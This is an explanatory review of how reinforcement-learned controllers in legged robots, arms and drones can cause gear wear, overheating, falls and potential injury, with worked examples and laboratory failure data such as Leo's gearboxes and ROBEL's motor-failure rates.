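# Unsafe actions by reinforcement-learned controllers in robots and vehicles: damage, mission failure and injury

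## Learned controllers and the harm a wrong action can do

A controller is the program that turns a machine's sensor readings into commands for its motors. For most of the history of robotics, engineers wrote controllers themselves from equations describing the machine. In reinforcement learning, a computer instead tries out commands, scores the results, and adjusts the program to make high-scoring commands more likely. A controller produced this way is called a *learned controller*.

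*Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning entirely in simulation as a widely used way to train four-legged and humanoid robots to walk. The same approach has produced drones that beat human champions at racing. But the score used in training covers only what its designers thought to include, so a command that scored well can still wreck a gearbox, make the robot fall down a staircase or push a steel arm into somebody's hand.

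### One control step

*Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes a four-legged robot whose computer takes readings fifty times a second. The readings are the angle and speed of every joint, the rotation of the body, the direction of gravity, the speed and turn that a user has requested, and the last command sent. A small neural network with three layers of 128 units takes these readings and outputs twelve numbers, one target angle for each motorised joint. The network is the *policy*, the function that maps readings to the next command, and the twelve numbers are the *action*.

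A simpler routine below the policy, called a PD (proportional-derivative) controller, turns each target angle into a torque, the twisting force at the joint. It acts like a spring with a damper, pulling the joint towards the target in proportion to the distance left and resisting its motion in proportion to its speed. The controller runs 200 times a second and uses each set of targets four times. *GaitSpan* (2026) uses the same arrangement for a humanoid. Some policies skip the targets and command torque directly; *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) covers both kinds.

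The motor then draws current, the gearbox multiplies the motor's torque, and the leg pushes on the floor. The floor pushes back, with a force of up to three times body weight in a running quadruped, according to Frey and colleagues. Twenty milliseconds after the last sensor reading, the sensors take a new one and the control loop repeats.

The spring rule affects how much harm a wrong action can do. If the target jumps far from the joint's current position, the torque jumps too, up to the motor's limit. If an obstacle stops the joint short of its target, the motor keeps applying torque.

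### Where the policy comes from

At each training step, the controller receives a *reward*, a single number that scores the result. The quadruped in *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) gained points for matching the requested speed, lifting its feet and keeping a regular gait. It lost points for high torque, large changes between consecutive actions, and pushing a joint past its position or speed limit. The position-limit term has a weight of −100 and the speed-tracking term a weight of 5, but the terms have different units, so the designers' priorities can't be ranked from the weights alone.

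Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for a little less. This is the standard formulation in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026). A step that scores badly may therefore be worth taking if it leads to higher rewards later. The reward for a good footfall may also arrive many steps later, and working out which action led to it is one of the hard parts of the method. After training, the robot runs the policy without a reward signal, whether or not its actions would still have scored well.

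The learning program isn't given the right action, so it has to find it by *exploration*, trying actions other than its current best guess, commonly by adding random variation to its actions. This takes many attempts. *Simulator Adaptation* used 4,096 simulated robots in parallel and about 1.97 billion samples. At fifty steps a second, one real robot would have to walk nonstop for about fifteen months to collect as many, and it would fall often at the start.

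This is why policies are trained in simulators. The differences between a simulator and the physical machine that make a policy behave differently on hardware are called the *sim-to-real gap*. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) breaks it down into many smaller gaps. Most simulators treat a motor as if it delivered the commanded torque at once, but real motors lag, and real gears have backlash, a little free play between the teeth. Battery voltage sags under load, which lowers the maximum torque. Parts warm up and wear. Simulators also simplify contact, such as a foot on gravel or a gripper on a cable.

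Some of these differences only make the robot clumsier. A policy that earned its high score by relying on an error in the simulator is worse, because even a perfect record in simulation is then very weak evidence of how it will behave on hardware. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that moving such a policy onto a real robot can endanger the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby. A common defence is to vary friction, mass and similar properties at random during training, so that the policy tolerates a range of conditions. Frey and colleagues point out that the resulting behaviour is a compromise that doesn't quite suit any particular robot.

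### Imitation and classical control

Imitation learning trains a network to reproduce the recorded actions of an expert, often a person operating the robot by remote control. According to *LeRobot* (2026), this removes the need to design a reward and reduces the risk from exploration. A controller trained only on demonstrations is *imitation-trained*, and evidence about it does not necessarily apply to learned controllers.

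In classical feedback control, an engineer works out the rule from a model of the machine. The PD controller above is a simple example. A more elaborate one is model predictive control, which uses the model to plan a short sequence of commands, carries out the first and then plans again. Engineers can also use the model to prove things about the controller. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) write in *Safe Learning in Robotics* that control theory offers guarantees under known operating conditions, while reinforcement learning adapts readily to new ones but without formal guarantees. Five years later, Frey and colleagues still list the certification of walking policies as an open problem, with a substantial gap between what legged robots can do and what anyone can prove about it. Classical control can be unsafe too, because its guarantees are only as good as the model, and simplified models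 of walking robots tend to fail on rough ground.

Real controllers also don't always fit these definitions neatly. Many humanoids run policies trained with reinforcement learning to follow recorded human movements. These count as learned controllers because a reward shaped the policy. A learned policy also usually runs on top of a classical PD controller, so a robot "under reinforcement learning" typically uses both.

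### Damage, mission failure and injury

Mechanical damage is the most ordinary harm. Gear teeth develop fatigue cracks when the load on them reverses often enough. Falls bend frames and break sensors. Motors overheat, and *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) notes that sustained overheating may damage the hardware. The main source of that heat grows with the square of the torque, so doubling the torque roughly quadruples it. A robot that walks on deeply bent legs may overheat its knee motors even while its gait looks stable.

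Mission failure means that the task ends early, whether or not anything breaks. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) had a Go2, a commercial four-legged robot made by the Chinese company Unitree, carry 5 kg at one metre per second. Under a learned controller without a heat model in its reward, the robot shut down after 19 minutes and 1.1 km because a motor overheated. With a policy whose reward penalised the temperatures that its gait would eventually produce, it walked for 174 minutes and 10 km, until the battery ran out, even though the room was warmer (26 °C against 22 °C). Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, using another Unitree model, the A1, carrying 3 kg. Overheating protection stopped the robot after about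 7 minutes, whereas with a heat-aware policy it ran for more than 27 minutes.

The robot could overheat during the 19-minute walk without any single extreme action, because the gait put too much of the load on a few joints at every step. The heat built up over a far longer time than the few seconds of a training episode. The shutdown was a safety measure that protected the motor but ended the mission. Part of the problem is the robot's hardware, since even an unloaded stock Go2 overheats after about two hours.

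The spring rule alone can lead to injury to people or patients. If a robot arm receives a target on the far side of a person's hand, it moves until it meets the hand, then keeps pushing because it has not reached the target. Similarly, if a policy places the tip of a surgical instrument a few millimetres too deep, the instrument pushes against tissue. These examples are hypothetical, but they show why a small error in an action can matter more near a body than a large one in an empty room.

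A single event can damage the robot, end its mission and injure someone, as when a humanoid falls down a staircase onto a person.

### Harm during training and after deployment

A learned controller can do harm during training and after it, and Brunke and colleagues ask for safety at both stages.

Training on real hardware is hazardous because the program explores deliberately, sending commands whose results it cannot yet predict. At the start, these may be more or less random. *ROBEL* (2019) introduced cheap, repairable robots for this kind of work because aggressive exploration can cause wear and permanent damage. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), a plain-language account by researchers in the field, adds that random exploration can exceed a robot's limits, and that on real platforms this often ends in a major system failure. The people at risk are mostly researchers, who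 know what the machine is doing and can stand near a stop button.

Simulation removes most of this hazard because a simulated robot's falls and collisions damage no hardware. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2024), a survey of real-world results, found that successful learning on physical robots was much rarer than training in simulation followed by direct transfer. When a physical robot does learn by trial and error, people have to return it to its starting position after each attempt and keep it safe, and the survey found no current alternative to this human supervision.

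After deployment the policy normally stops exploring, but its best guess may still be wrong because of the sim-to-real gap, a situation that never came up in training, or something the reward left out. Simulator training therefore postpones the danger more than it removes it. Even a policy trained for a billion simulated steps is untested on hardware until its first physical trial. Later on, the people nearby may be customers or passers-by who know nothing about learned controllers.

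### Limits and smoothness

Much of the work on preventing harm is meant to keep actions within limits or to make them smooth. In a car, a *limit* restricts how far the steering wheel may turn, while *smoothness* concerns how quickly it may move from one position to another. A driver who repeatedly swings the wheel from one permitted extreme to the other stays within the limit but will still leave the road.

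In robots, a limit may apply to the action itself or to its consequences, such as the force on an object or the distance to a person. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) limits the action. Whatever target angle the policy outputs, a small routine adjusts it before it reaches the motor, so that a joint already at its mechanical end stop can move away from the stop but is never driven further towards it. The −100 penalty in *Isaac Sim-to-Real* concerns the same kind of boundary, but it applies only during training and discourages crossing without preventing it. Brunke and colleagues distinguish limits that hold with certainty, limits that hold with a stated probability, and limits that training merely encourages. The word "constraint" is used for all three, so a claim about constraints can be unclear unless it specifies which kind it means.

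Smooth actions change little from one control step to the next. A policy that runs at fifty steps a second could, in principle, send a joint back and forth twenty-five times a second, and each reversal would stress the gears. Why maximising reward can lead to such behaviour is both a theoretical and an experimental question. Smoothness alone doesn't determine whether an action is right, since a car can steer smoothly into a wall and a robot that has tripped needs to move its foot fast.

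### From theory to accident reports

The evidence ranges from tightly controlled to barely controlled. Theory can show that, under certain assumptions, a certain kind of reward favours a certain kind of action. Laboratory records document wear and falls in real machines. Training experiments compare policies that differ in one ingredient, and bench tests with robot arms and surgical instruments measure what happens on contact. Road and flight trials test the controller in traffic or in the air, usually with a person ready to take over. Incident reports are the least controlled evidence, and although they are closest to the harm that people care about, they are the weakest guide to its cause.

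A video of a robot accident does not show how the robot was controlled. A humanoid that flails on a stage may be running a learned policy or replaying a fixed routine under a classical controller, somebody off camera may be steering it, or a sensor may have failed. Frey and colleagues describe delivery robots that mix remote operation with shared autonomy, so even the presence of an operator would not show who or what chose a particular step. Filters and protective logic inside the motor drives, which manufacturers often keep closed, can also alter a command after the policy has sent it. To trace an injury or a breakage to a learned controller, an investigator needs to know which controller was active at that moment and, ideally, to have a log of the actions it sent.

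## Why maximising reward can produce abrupt or dangerous actions

Sometimes a policy that sends violent motor commands is close to the best one for the reward its designers wrote, and they have to change the reward. In other cases the reward may be fine, but training has missed a gentler policy that would have scored higher. The jerky motor signal looks much the same in both cases.

### Costs missing from the reward

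If a drone's controller is rewarded only for how closely the drone follows its pilot's commands, a policy with steady motor signals scores the same as one that tracks equally well with signals that jump up and down at every step. Training therefore does not favour the steady policy, even though the other heats the motors and drains the battery.

Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the standard formulation of reinforcement learning doesn't account for smoothness. In simulation, they trained drone controllers on tracking error alone, and the motor signals oscillated heavily. When they added a smoothness term (a method called CAPS), the controllers tracked about as well with peak motor use below 20%. Most of the extra motor activity hadn't improved tracking, but the original reward didn't penalise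 it.

A controller also has no incentive to limit force or heat if the reward doesn't account for them. If the reward for a robot arm depends only on whether a peg ends up in its hole, pushing with 50 newtons earns as much as pushing with 5. The Go2 that overheated after 19 minutes had learned to walk under a reward without a heat model.

### Switching between extremes

Harsh actions often increase a robot's reward, because a large command corrects an error sooner and the robot usually loses reward for every step it spends away from its goal.

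Mysore and colleagues built one of the simplest possible tracking tasks, moving a point along a line to a goal. The policy receives the distance to the goal, and the point moves by exactly the amount of the action. There is no momentum, delay or noise, so the ideal action equals the distance.

Suppose the point is at 0 and the goal is at 0.3. An action of 0.3 reaches the goal in one step, and an action of 0 then keeps the point there. If the policy can only choose +1 or −1, the point moves from 0 to 1, overshooting by 0.7, then moves back to 0 and keeps alternating between the two. Its average error is 0.5, which is worse than the constant error of 0.3 it would have if it never moved.

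The agents in the experiment had no such restriction, yet they learned a nearly two-valued policy and their actions oscillated. The ideal policy scores higher, so the reward isn't the cause. Mysore and colleagues suspect a local minimum, where small changes to the policy don't improve it even though a very different policy would be better. The agents seem to start oscillating early in training and never stop.

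In other tasks, switching between extremes is optimal. Control engineers have studied this since the 1950s under the name *bang-bang control*. The fastest way to move a frictionless cart to a new spot and stop there is to push at full force for the first half of the distance and brake at full force for the second half.

In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021), Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues work out when this happens. They consider a machine whose motion changes in proportion to the action *a*, which can take any value from −1 to 1. The machine receives a reward that depends on its state, minus a penalty *c(a)* for the action. Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard result in optimal control, reduces the problem at each moment to choosing the *a* that maximises *q × a − c(a)*. Here *q* is the future reward that one more unit of action would bring by changing the state.

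Without an action cost, only *q × a* is left, which is a straight line in *a* and so is highest at one end of the allowed range. The best action is therefore full force whenever *q* isn't zero, however small it is. The table shows the best action for a small and a large *q* under two kinds of cost.

| Cost of the action | Best action | *q* = 0.4 | *q* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full force in the direction of *q* | 1 | 1 |
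| The size of *a*, like fuel | Nothing if *q* is between −1 and 1, otherwise full force | 0 | 1 |
| The square of *a*, like energy | Half of *q*, up to full force | 0.2 | 1 |

Penalising the square of the force leads to moderate actions, because each extra unit of force adds a larger penalty than the one before. The best action is still extreme if enough future reward depends on it.

When *q* stays at exactly zero for a while, the rule doesn't determine the action. In a continuous version of the tracking task, this happens at the goal, where no push brings any further reward. Staying there takes an action of zero. A controller that can take only the extreme actions would have to switch between them infinitely fast to stay there, which engineers call chattering. If it acts in discrete time steps, it overshoots instead, like the point that jumps between 0 and 1.

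The derivation assumes continuous time and no randomness, so it doesn't strictly apply to controllers that act in steps. Seyde and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on simulated walking, running and balancing tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard benchmark. They compared ordinary policies, which can output any value in the range, with policies that can output only the two extremes. Across four learning algorithms, the restricted policies generally did about as well.

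The ordinary policies also mostly drifted to the extremes by themselves. This fits the theory, because six of the eight tasks did not penalise actions. One task that did penalise them was to swing up a pole on a cart and balance it. The policy swung the pole up with full-force pushes, then held it with actions near zero.

The switching did no harm in the simulator. Seyde and colleagues suggest that the simulated body smooths out the jumps, since a heavy leg can't follow a command that reverses at every step. They warn that the same behaviour can damage real systems.

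### Steep policies and noisy sensors

When a joint holds still but its sensor reading wavers by 0.01, the change in the command depends on how steep the policy is. The usual measure of steepness is the *Lipschitz constant*, the largest factor by which a policy can magnify a small change in its input. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) defines this constant, *K*, by an inequality in which the distance between the actions for any two inputs is at most *K* times the distance between the inputs.

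With *K* = 50, a reading error of 0.01 can move the action by up to 0.5. If the action is a target angle in radians and the PD controller has a stiffness of 40 newton-metres per radian, a jump of 0.5 adds 20 newton-metres of torque at a joint that should be at rest. The next reading has a different error, so the action jumps again.

The extreme case in the tracking task is a policy that outputs only −1 or +1. Near the goal, even the smallest reading error can switch its action from one to the other, so no finite *K* is large enough.

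*Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (Xie, Karol and Hodgins, 2026) measures a policy's steepness with the action Jacobian, a matrix of how much each part of the action changes with each part of the robot's state. The paper associates a large Jacobian with rapid joint oscillation. This makes sense even without sensor noise, because each action moves the robot slightly, which changes the next reading, and a steep policy magnifies that change too.

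A simulator with perfect sensors does not penalise a policy for amplifying noise, so designers often randomise the readings during training. But 0.5 is a worst case, and a policy may be that steep only in a few states. Steepness can also be useful, and Kwak and Hwang note that applying a single limit on steepness to all states can rule out the best policy.

### Random exploration

To vary its actions, a learning program usually adds a random number drawn independently at each step. Xie and colleagues, for example, draw these numbers thirty times a second from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. Even if the policy's own output stays constant, the command then switches between rising and falling about twenty times a second, because the middle of any three consecutive random numbers has a two-in-three chance of being the highest or lowest.

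If a physical robot learns this way, the reversals go to its motors. The random numbers disappear after training, but Xie and colleagues argue that the jitter can remain. Some random jerks happen to score well, so training makes them more likely, and the policy learns to produce them without added noise.

Random noise is a plausible cause of jerky actions, but the evidence is mixed. Mysore and colleagues compared four common algorithms on simulated benchmarks. SAC and PPO learn policies that are themselves random, while DDPG and TD3 learn one action for each state and add noise only to explore. On a pendulum task, DDPG and TD3 were about five times as jerky as SAC and PPO. They suggest that randomness in the policy may help it become smooth, because the program tries a wider range of actions. On a four-legged "ant" task, DDPG was smoother than the unmodified versions of the other three, though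 it earned less than a tenth of their reward. So noise alone doesn't explain much, and how an algorithm uses it probably matters more.

### Rare harm in an average

Reinforcement learning maximises *expected* reward, the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Suppose a robot arm can move a part slowly or quickly. The quick motion earns 0.2 more reward, but it has a 0.001 probability of hitting someone, and the designers have set a penalty of 100 for that. The expected penalty is 0.1, so the quick motion still has the higher expected reward by 0.1, and an optimal policy chooses it every time. Over a thousand such motions, the chance of at least one hit is about 63%.

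A penalty of 100 for an injury cancels the reward gained from 500 quick motions. Since only one quick motion in a thousand causes an injury, the controller still earns more reward by moving quickly, so it can learn to do so without any fault in training.

OpenAI presented *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks for testing safe learning, with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the trips pay well enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly, and OpenAI reports seeing this kind of result in agents trained without constraints.

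Ray, Achiam and Amodei write in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that some errors are unacceptable, and that a robot working with people should never injure them while exploring. No finite penalty can guarantee this when a controller maximises expected reward, because the expected penalty can still be smaller than the expected gain if the gain is large enough or injury is unlikely enough.

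Designers can limit expected harm instead of penalising it in the reward, but expected harm is still an average. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that such a limit treats rare severe events and frequent mild ones as equal when their averages match. Harm scored at 100 once in a thousand attempts and harm scored at 0.1 in every attempt both average 0.1 per attempt, even though the first may be a broken hand and the second a scuffed gripper.

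### Errors that cost nothing in simulation

A simulated robot loses reward only for events that its simulator can produce. In *Tune to Learn*, Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) trained policies in simulation to move a Franka arm, a common research robot, to a target, then ran them on the real arm. They tried many combinations of stiffness and damping in the PD controller that carries out the policy's commands, and tuned the simulator to match the real arm for each combination.

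The main failure on the real arm was rapid oscillation. The PD controller was stable when given smooth commands, and the oscillation appeared only when the policy was reacting to the arm. Varying the simulator's parameters by up to 10% during training did not stop it.

Stiff and heavily damped settings were the worst, even though their simulators had matched the arm best. In the matching tests, where the arm followed a regular wave-like motion, their error was less than a tenth of that for the other settings. Bronars and colleagues think that a stiff controller responds to each small deviation with a large torque. When the policy reacts to a slight mismatch, the controller follows that reaction aggressively, and the arm ends up in states that the policy never encountered in training. If they are right, a policy can fail this way even when its simulator has passed a careful accuracy test.

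Sending commands less often reduced the share of runs with jitter from 21.8% at 100 commands a second to 5.0% at 10, probably because the joints had time to settle between commands. These percentages cover the whole grid of settings, including extreme ones, so they are not estimates of how often a sensibly tuned arm would shake.

Seyde and colleagues also tested their simulated robots with sensor noise, delays and lost signals, and the policies limited to extreme actions performed as well as the ordinary ones. These results don't contradict the experiment in which a real arm shook, because the tasks and policies differed.

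### Adding a penalty to the reward

The obvious remedy is to subtract points for large actions, rapid changes or high torque. According to Xie and colleagues, penalising changes in the action has been the prevailing approach for walking robots trained in simulation.

Penalising effort helps up to a point. The penalty favours the gentler of two policies that do the task equally well, and squaring it removes much of the incentive to switch between extremes. When Seyde and colleagues penalised the size of actions and the changes between them, a simulated quadruped's actions became smaller and smoother. But its gaits were only slightly more robust to disturbances, and it did worse at its original task.

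Choosing the penalty's weight is hard. Designers tend to keep it low so that the penalty doesn't interfere with the task, but Xie and colleagues note that this can make the penalty ineffective on difficult tasks. The penalty is one term in the total reward, and the program has to learn its effect through noisy trial and error.

A high weight on the action penalty can stop learning altogether. Seyde and colleagues rewarded simulated robots only when they were doing well and penalised every action. The ordinary policies ended with a total reward of zero, because moving was penalised immediately and they had not yet found the reward that would outweigh the penalty. Policies limited to the extreme actions still solved the tasks, because they could not reduce the penalty by using smaller actions.

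Even a workable penalty weight can suppress actions the robot needs. In *Athena-WBC*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for an 80 kg humanoid made by the Chinese company XPENG to imitate recorded human movements. In one version, they removed the penalties for effort and rapid change but kept those for foot slip and for exceeding joint position, speed and torque limits. The success rate rose from 98.18% to 99.46% on one set of movements and from 91.81% to 95.33% on a harder set.

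So the penalties had been blocking some movements that the robot could make. But the action rate, the change in the action from one step to the next, rose from 0.54 to 1.46, and Jiang and colleagues consider the resulting controller unfit for use on a robot. Their final version encouraged smoothness outside the reward and got most of the improvement with an action rate of 1.03, still nearly twice the original. It isn't obvious which end of this trade-off is safer, since a humanoid that can't move its foot quickly enough may fall.

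For rare harm, the penalty has to exceed the gain divided by the probability of harm. In the robot arm example, that is 0.2 divided by 0.001, or 200. If the probability is instead one in ten thousand, the penalty has to exceed 2,000. Designers rarely know the probability before training, and it changes as the policy changes. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) make the more general point that suitable weights depend on how the machine and its surroundings respond to actions, which the learning program doesn't know in advance.

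They also describe a task for which no fixed weights work. A robot moves between a base and two regions. From the base it has to go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. The robot can achieve this by tossing a coin at every step to choose between its two options.

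Now try to get the same result by paying 1 point for each step at the base and a fixed amount for each step in a region:

- If one region pays more than the other, the best policy never visits the cheaper one.
- If both pay the same amount, less than 1, the robot returns to the base after every visit. It spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the two regions.
- If both pay the same amount, more than 1, it parks in one region for ever.
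- If both pay exactly 1, every policy earns the same, so nothing singles out the right one.

This example shows that the right weight doesn't always exist. It doesn't prove that smoothness penalties must fail, because it is about dividing time rather than motor commands.

OpenAI proposes that designers choose an acceptable collision rate and let the training program raise the penalty for collisions until the car meets that rate. The designers then don't have to guess the penalty. However, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that in some tasks, including the one with the two regions, automatically adjusted weights never settle on values that give the right policy. In those tasks, the robot meets its requirements only if the adjustment continues while it operates.

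A penalty also applies only to the quantity it measures, and only in the environment where the robot trains. Penalising rapid changes does not prevent a slow, steady push against someone's hand. Mysore and colleagues report that an earlier drone controller, trained in simulation with a reward carefully engineered for smooth control, still oscillated enough on the real drone to overheat the motors.

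### How often this happens

None of these arguments establishes how often real machines behave this way. The theory of bang-bang control describes the best policy for a given reward, but training finds only an approximation, which may be gentler or worse. Rewards for physical robots usually include some penalties already, and the electronics between the policy and the motor may clip or smooth a bad command. A Lipschitz constant limits the worst reaction to noise but does not measure how often that reaction occurs. The probability of 0.001 in the robot arm example is made up, and researchers would have to measure it for a real robot. To estimate how often any of these failures happens, researchers need to count failures on physical machines over a known number of operating hours.

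## Wear, breakage and falls recorded on laboratory robots

Leo, a two-legged robot at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, could wear out its gears before it learned to walk. Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues (2017) write in *Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning* that Leo's gearboxes withstand only five minutes of learning from scratch. Leo lasts longer if the learning program first copies a preprogrammed controller and then improves on it.

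The five-minute figure comes from a master's thesis on the same robot, Meijdam's *Learning while preventing mechanical failure due to random motions* (2013). Meijdam traced the stress on a learning robot to three sources. Some tasks load the parts heavily however well the robot does them. The robot also has to get into harmful states before it can learn to avoid them. An untrained controller also sends rapid, more or less random commands. Meijdam considered only the random commands avoidable, because they aren't essential to learning.

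### How reversals break a gear

While a motor pushes in one direction, each gear tooth rests against one side of the gap between two teeth on the next gear. When the torque changes sign, the motor turns freely through the backlash until the teeth knock together on the other side. Each of these re-engagements bends the tooth the opposite way from before, and this kind of load reversal leads to fatigue cracks.

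Leo's controller could cause many of these knocks. About thirty times a second, it set each motor's voltage to one of seven evenly spaced levels between −10.7 and +10.7 volts, and it could switch from one extreme to the other in a single step. The last gear in each gearbox was aluminium, which knocks damage more easily than hardened steel.

To predict when a gear will fail, Koryakovskiy and colleagues use Meijdam's method of adding up small portions of damage. Each re-engagement adds

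1 / (45 × *N*)

to a running total *J*, the fatigue. *N* is the number of complete reversals that the gear material survives at that torque, and 45 is the number of teeth, which the formula assumes share the load equally. The gear should fail when *J* reaches 1.

For example, if the torque is so high that *N* is only 200, each re-engagement uses up 1/9,000 of the gear's life. If the gear re-engages at every control step, thirty times a second, it fails after five minutes. If gentler commands raise *N* to 20,000, the same 9,000 re-engagements use up only 1% of its life. A controller can therefore reduce gear wear by reversing less often or with less torque.

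The formula ignores falls and the impact of the feet on the ground, although Meijdam's earlier experiments suggested that both shorten the robot's life considerably. It also assumes that the gear teeth share the load equally, which is doubtful because a leg joint swings through only part of a circle. A few teeth probably take most of the load, and if so, the real gear would fail sooner than the formula predicts.

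### Comparing ways to explore

Koryakovskiy and colleagues wanted to know whether a different way of exploring would do less damage. They tried nine methods, with 50 learning runs for each, and rewarded fast, energy-efficient walking. They ran all of this in a simulator, because learning on the real Leo would have kept damaging it. Four of the methods cover the main ideas:

- *Greedy* always takes the action with the highest estimated future reward and adds no randomness.
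- *Epsilon-greedy* does the same in 95% of steps and picks any of the seven voltages at random in the other 5%.
- *Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise* adds a random amount to the greedy choice. The amount drifts gradually instead of jumping at every step.
- *PADA* (previous action-dependent action), which comes from Meijdam's thesis, lets the voltage stay the same or move by one level per step. It picks the best of these options, or a random one in 5% of steps.

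The table also includes PADA-2, which allows two levels per step, and a combination of PADA with the drifting noise. MTBF is the mean time between failures, here the predicted time until *J* reaches 1. The return is the total reward, without any discount for later rewards.

| Method | Fatigue *J* over the run | MTBF at the start (minutes) | MTBF after learning (minutes) | Falls | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
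| Greedy | 69 | 4.4 | 13 | 1,984 | 1,908 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 79 | 4.4 | 12 | 3,529 | 2,109 |
| Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise | 58 | 5.2 | 54 | 15,919 | 3,501 |
| PADA | 1.9 | 339 | 699 | 5,099 | 1,824 |
| PADA-2 | 4.9 | 73 | 166 | 2,962 | 1,930 |
| PADA with the noise | 2.9 | 378 | 1,292 | 12,435 | 2,811 |

A fatigue of 69 means that a real robot would have worn out about 69 gears. PADA cuts this to about two. PADA's MTBF is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 339 ± 251 minutes), but its lower bound of 88 minutes is still well above the greedy method's upper bound of about five minutes.

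Greedy and epsilon-greedy both started with a mean time between failures of 4.4 minutes, so the deliberately random actions can't be what wore out the gears so quickly. Another method, which restricted only the random actions to nearby voltages, started at the same figure. The gears lasted much longer only when the restriction covered every action.

Meijdam describes one way a greedy controller can behave randomly. Designers often set the initial reward estimates too high to encourage the controller to try every action. Each time it tries an action, it lowers that action's estimate, so a different action looks best at the next step. Koryakovskiy and colleagues didn't study high initial estimates, but any untrained estimates are close to arbitrary, and the voltage that looked best probably kept changing for a similar reason.

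Even after training, with exploration switched off, the policy learned with the greedy method would still break a gear in about 13 minutes. The policy learned with epsilon-greedy exploration still switched the voltage rapidly between positive and negative. Leo's reward favoured saving energy, but apparently that wasn't enough to make the policy gentle on the robot.

### Fewer broken gears, more falls

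PADA caused about 2.5 times as many falls as the greedy method. Koryakovskiy and colleagues suggest that a robot about to fall may need to reverse a motor immediately. With PADA, going from full voltage in one direction to full voltage in the other takes six steps, or a fifth of a second.

The results for PADA-2, which needs only three steps for a full reversal, fit this explanation. It caused about 40% fewer falls than PADA but wore out about five gears instead of two. It also caused fewer falls and wore out fewer gears than epsilon-greedy, and its return was lower by less than the uncertainty in the two figures. So protecting the gears conflicts with preventing falls when the restriction is strict, but a moderate restriction was better for this robot than the standard method.

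The noise method that didn't restrict the voltage caused by far the most falls, eight times as many as the greedy method. Its noise changes so slowly that it can push a joint the same way for many consecutive steps, which probably tips the robot over. It also produced the best walking, although Leo lifted its legs high and its foot moved at 0.87 metres per second just before landing, compared with 0.66 after epsilon-greedy learning. Each figure comes from only five runs, and the spreads overlap. If the difference is real, the higher return came with harder footfalls, which *J* doesn't include.

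Compared with the greedy method, PADA saves about 67 gears but adds about 3,100 falls, or 47 extra falls for each gear saved. It is the better choice if 47 falls do less damage than one worn-out gear. Koryakovskiy and colleagues recommend PADA or one of its variants for Leo because of the robot's aluminium gears. For a robot that is easily damaged by falling, they recommend the greedy method or one of several methods that add small amounts of noise.

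Two sentences in their paper conflict with these results. In one, they write that choosing actions near the previous action "dramatically reduces" the MTBF, but both the table and Meijdam's thesis show a large increase. In the other, they rank PADA with the noise just behind the greedy method for fewest falls, although that variant caused 12,435. They probably meant the variant that added the noise in only 5% of steps, which caused 2,098 falls.

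Some physical tests support the simulations. Meijdam tested motors of the type used in Leo, and according to Koryakovskiy and colleagues, they lasted longer when changes in the control signal were limited. Meijdam also trained a controller on a physical pendulum and compared PADA with a low-pass filter, which smooths each command before it reaches the motor. PADA reduced the number of re-engagements, while the filter reduced the damage from each one.

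In Meijdam's simulation of Leo, both methods raised the predicted mean time between failures by a factor of 108, to 39,000 seconds, or almost eleven hours. They usually reduced the final walking performance, but Meijdam could limit the loss by lifting the restriction after the early, erratic phase of learning. An unrestricted policy may keep wearing out the gears, however, as the 13-minute figure for the greedy method suggests.

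The five minutes from Meijdam's thesis is close to the 4.4 minutes from the later simulation, but this agreement isn't independent confirmation because both studies use the same fatigue formula.

### Broken motors over thousands of hours

*ROBEL*, the project that introduced cheap robots for learning on real hardware, has a much longer physical record. It includes a three-fingered hand with nine motors, D'Claw, and a four-legged robot with twelve, D'Kitty. Two laboratories about 60 miles apart logged their use over twelve months:

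| Laboratory | Training hours | Broken motors | Broken motors per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 19 | 2.1 |
| B | 5,000 | 10 | 2.0 |

Together, the two laboratories recorded about one broken motor every 480 hours. The counts are approximate and include the period when the robots were still under development, so the finished design may fail less often. The close match between the laboratories' failure rates is partly luck. With only ten failures, the second laboratory's results would fit any underlying rate from about 1 to 3.7 per 1,000 hours.

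*ROBEL*'s record shows that some robots can survive months of learning, but it doesn't refute the prediction of five minutes for Leo. That prediction is for one gear under a controller that sets the motor voltage directly. *ROBEL*'s policies send target angles, which a controller inside the motor turns into current, and this may soften some of the jumps. The robots also do different tasks, and although both projects used motors from the Dynamixel line, the models differ.

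A robot can survive even when its policy moves it roughly. *ROBEL* counts how often a joint comes close to its end stops or exceeds limits on speed and current. Two learned policies succeeded at turning an object at a steady speed but often violated these limits. Collisions also shook screws loose, and tightening them was the main maintenance job.

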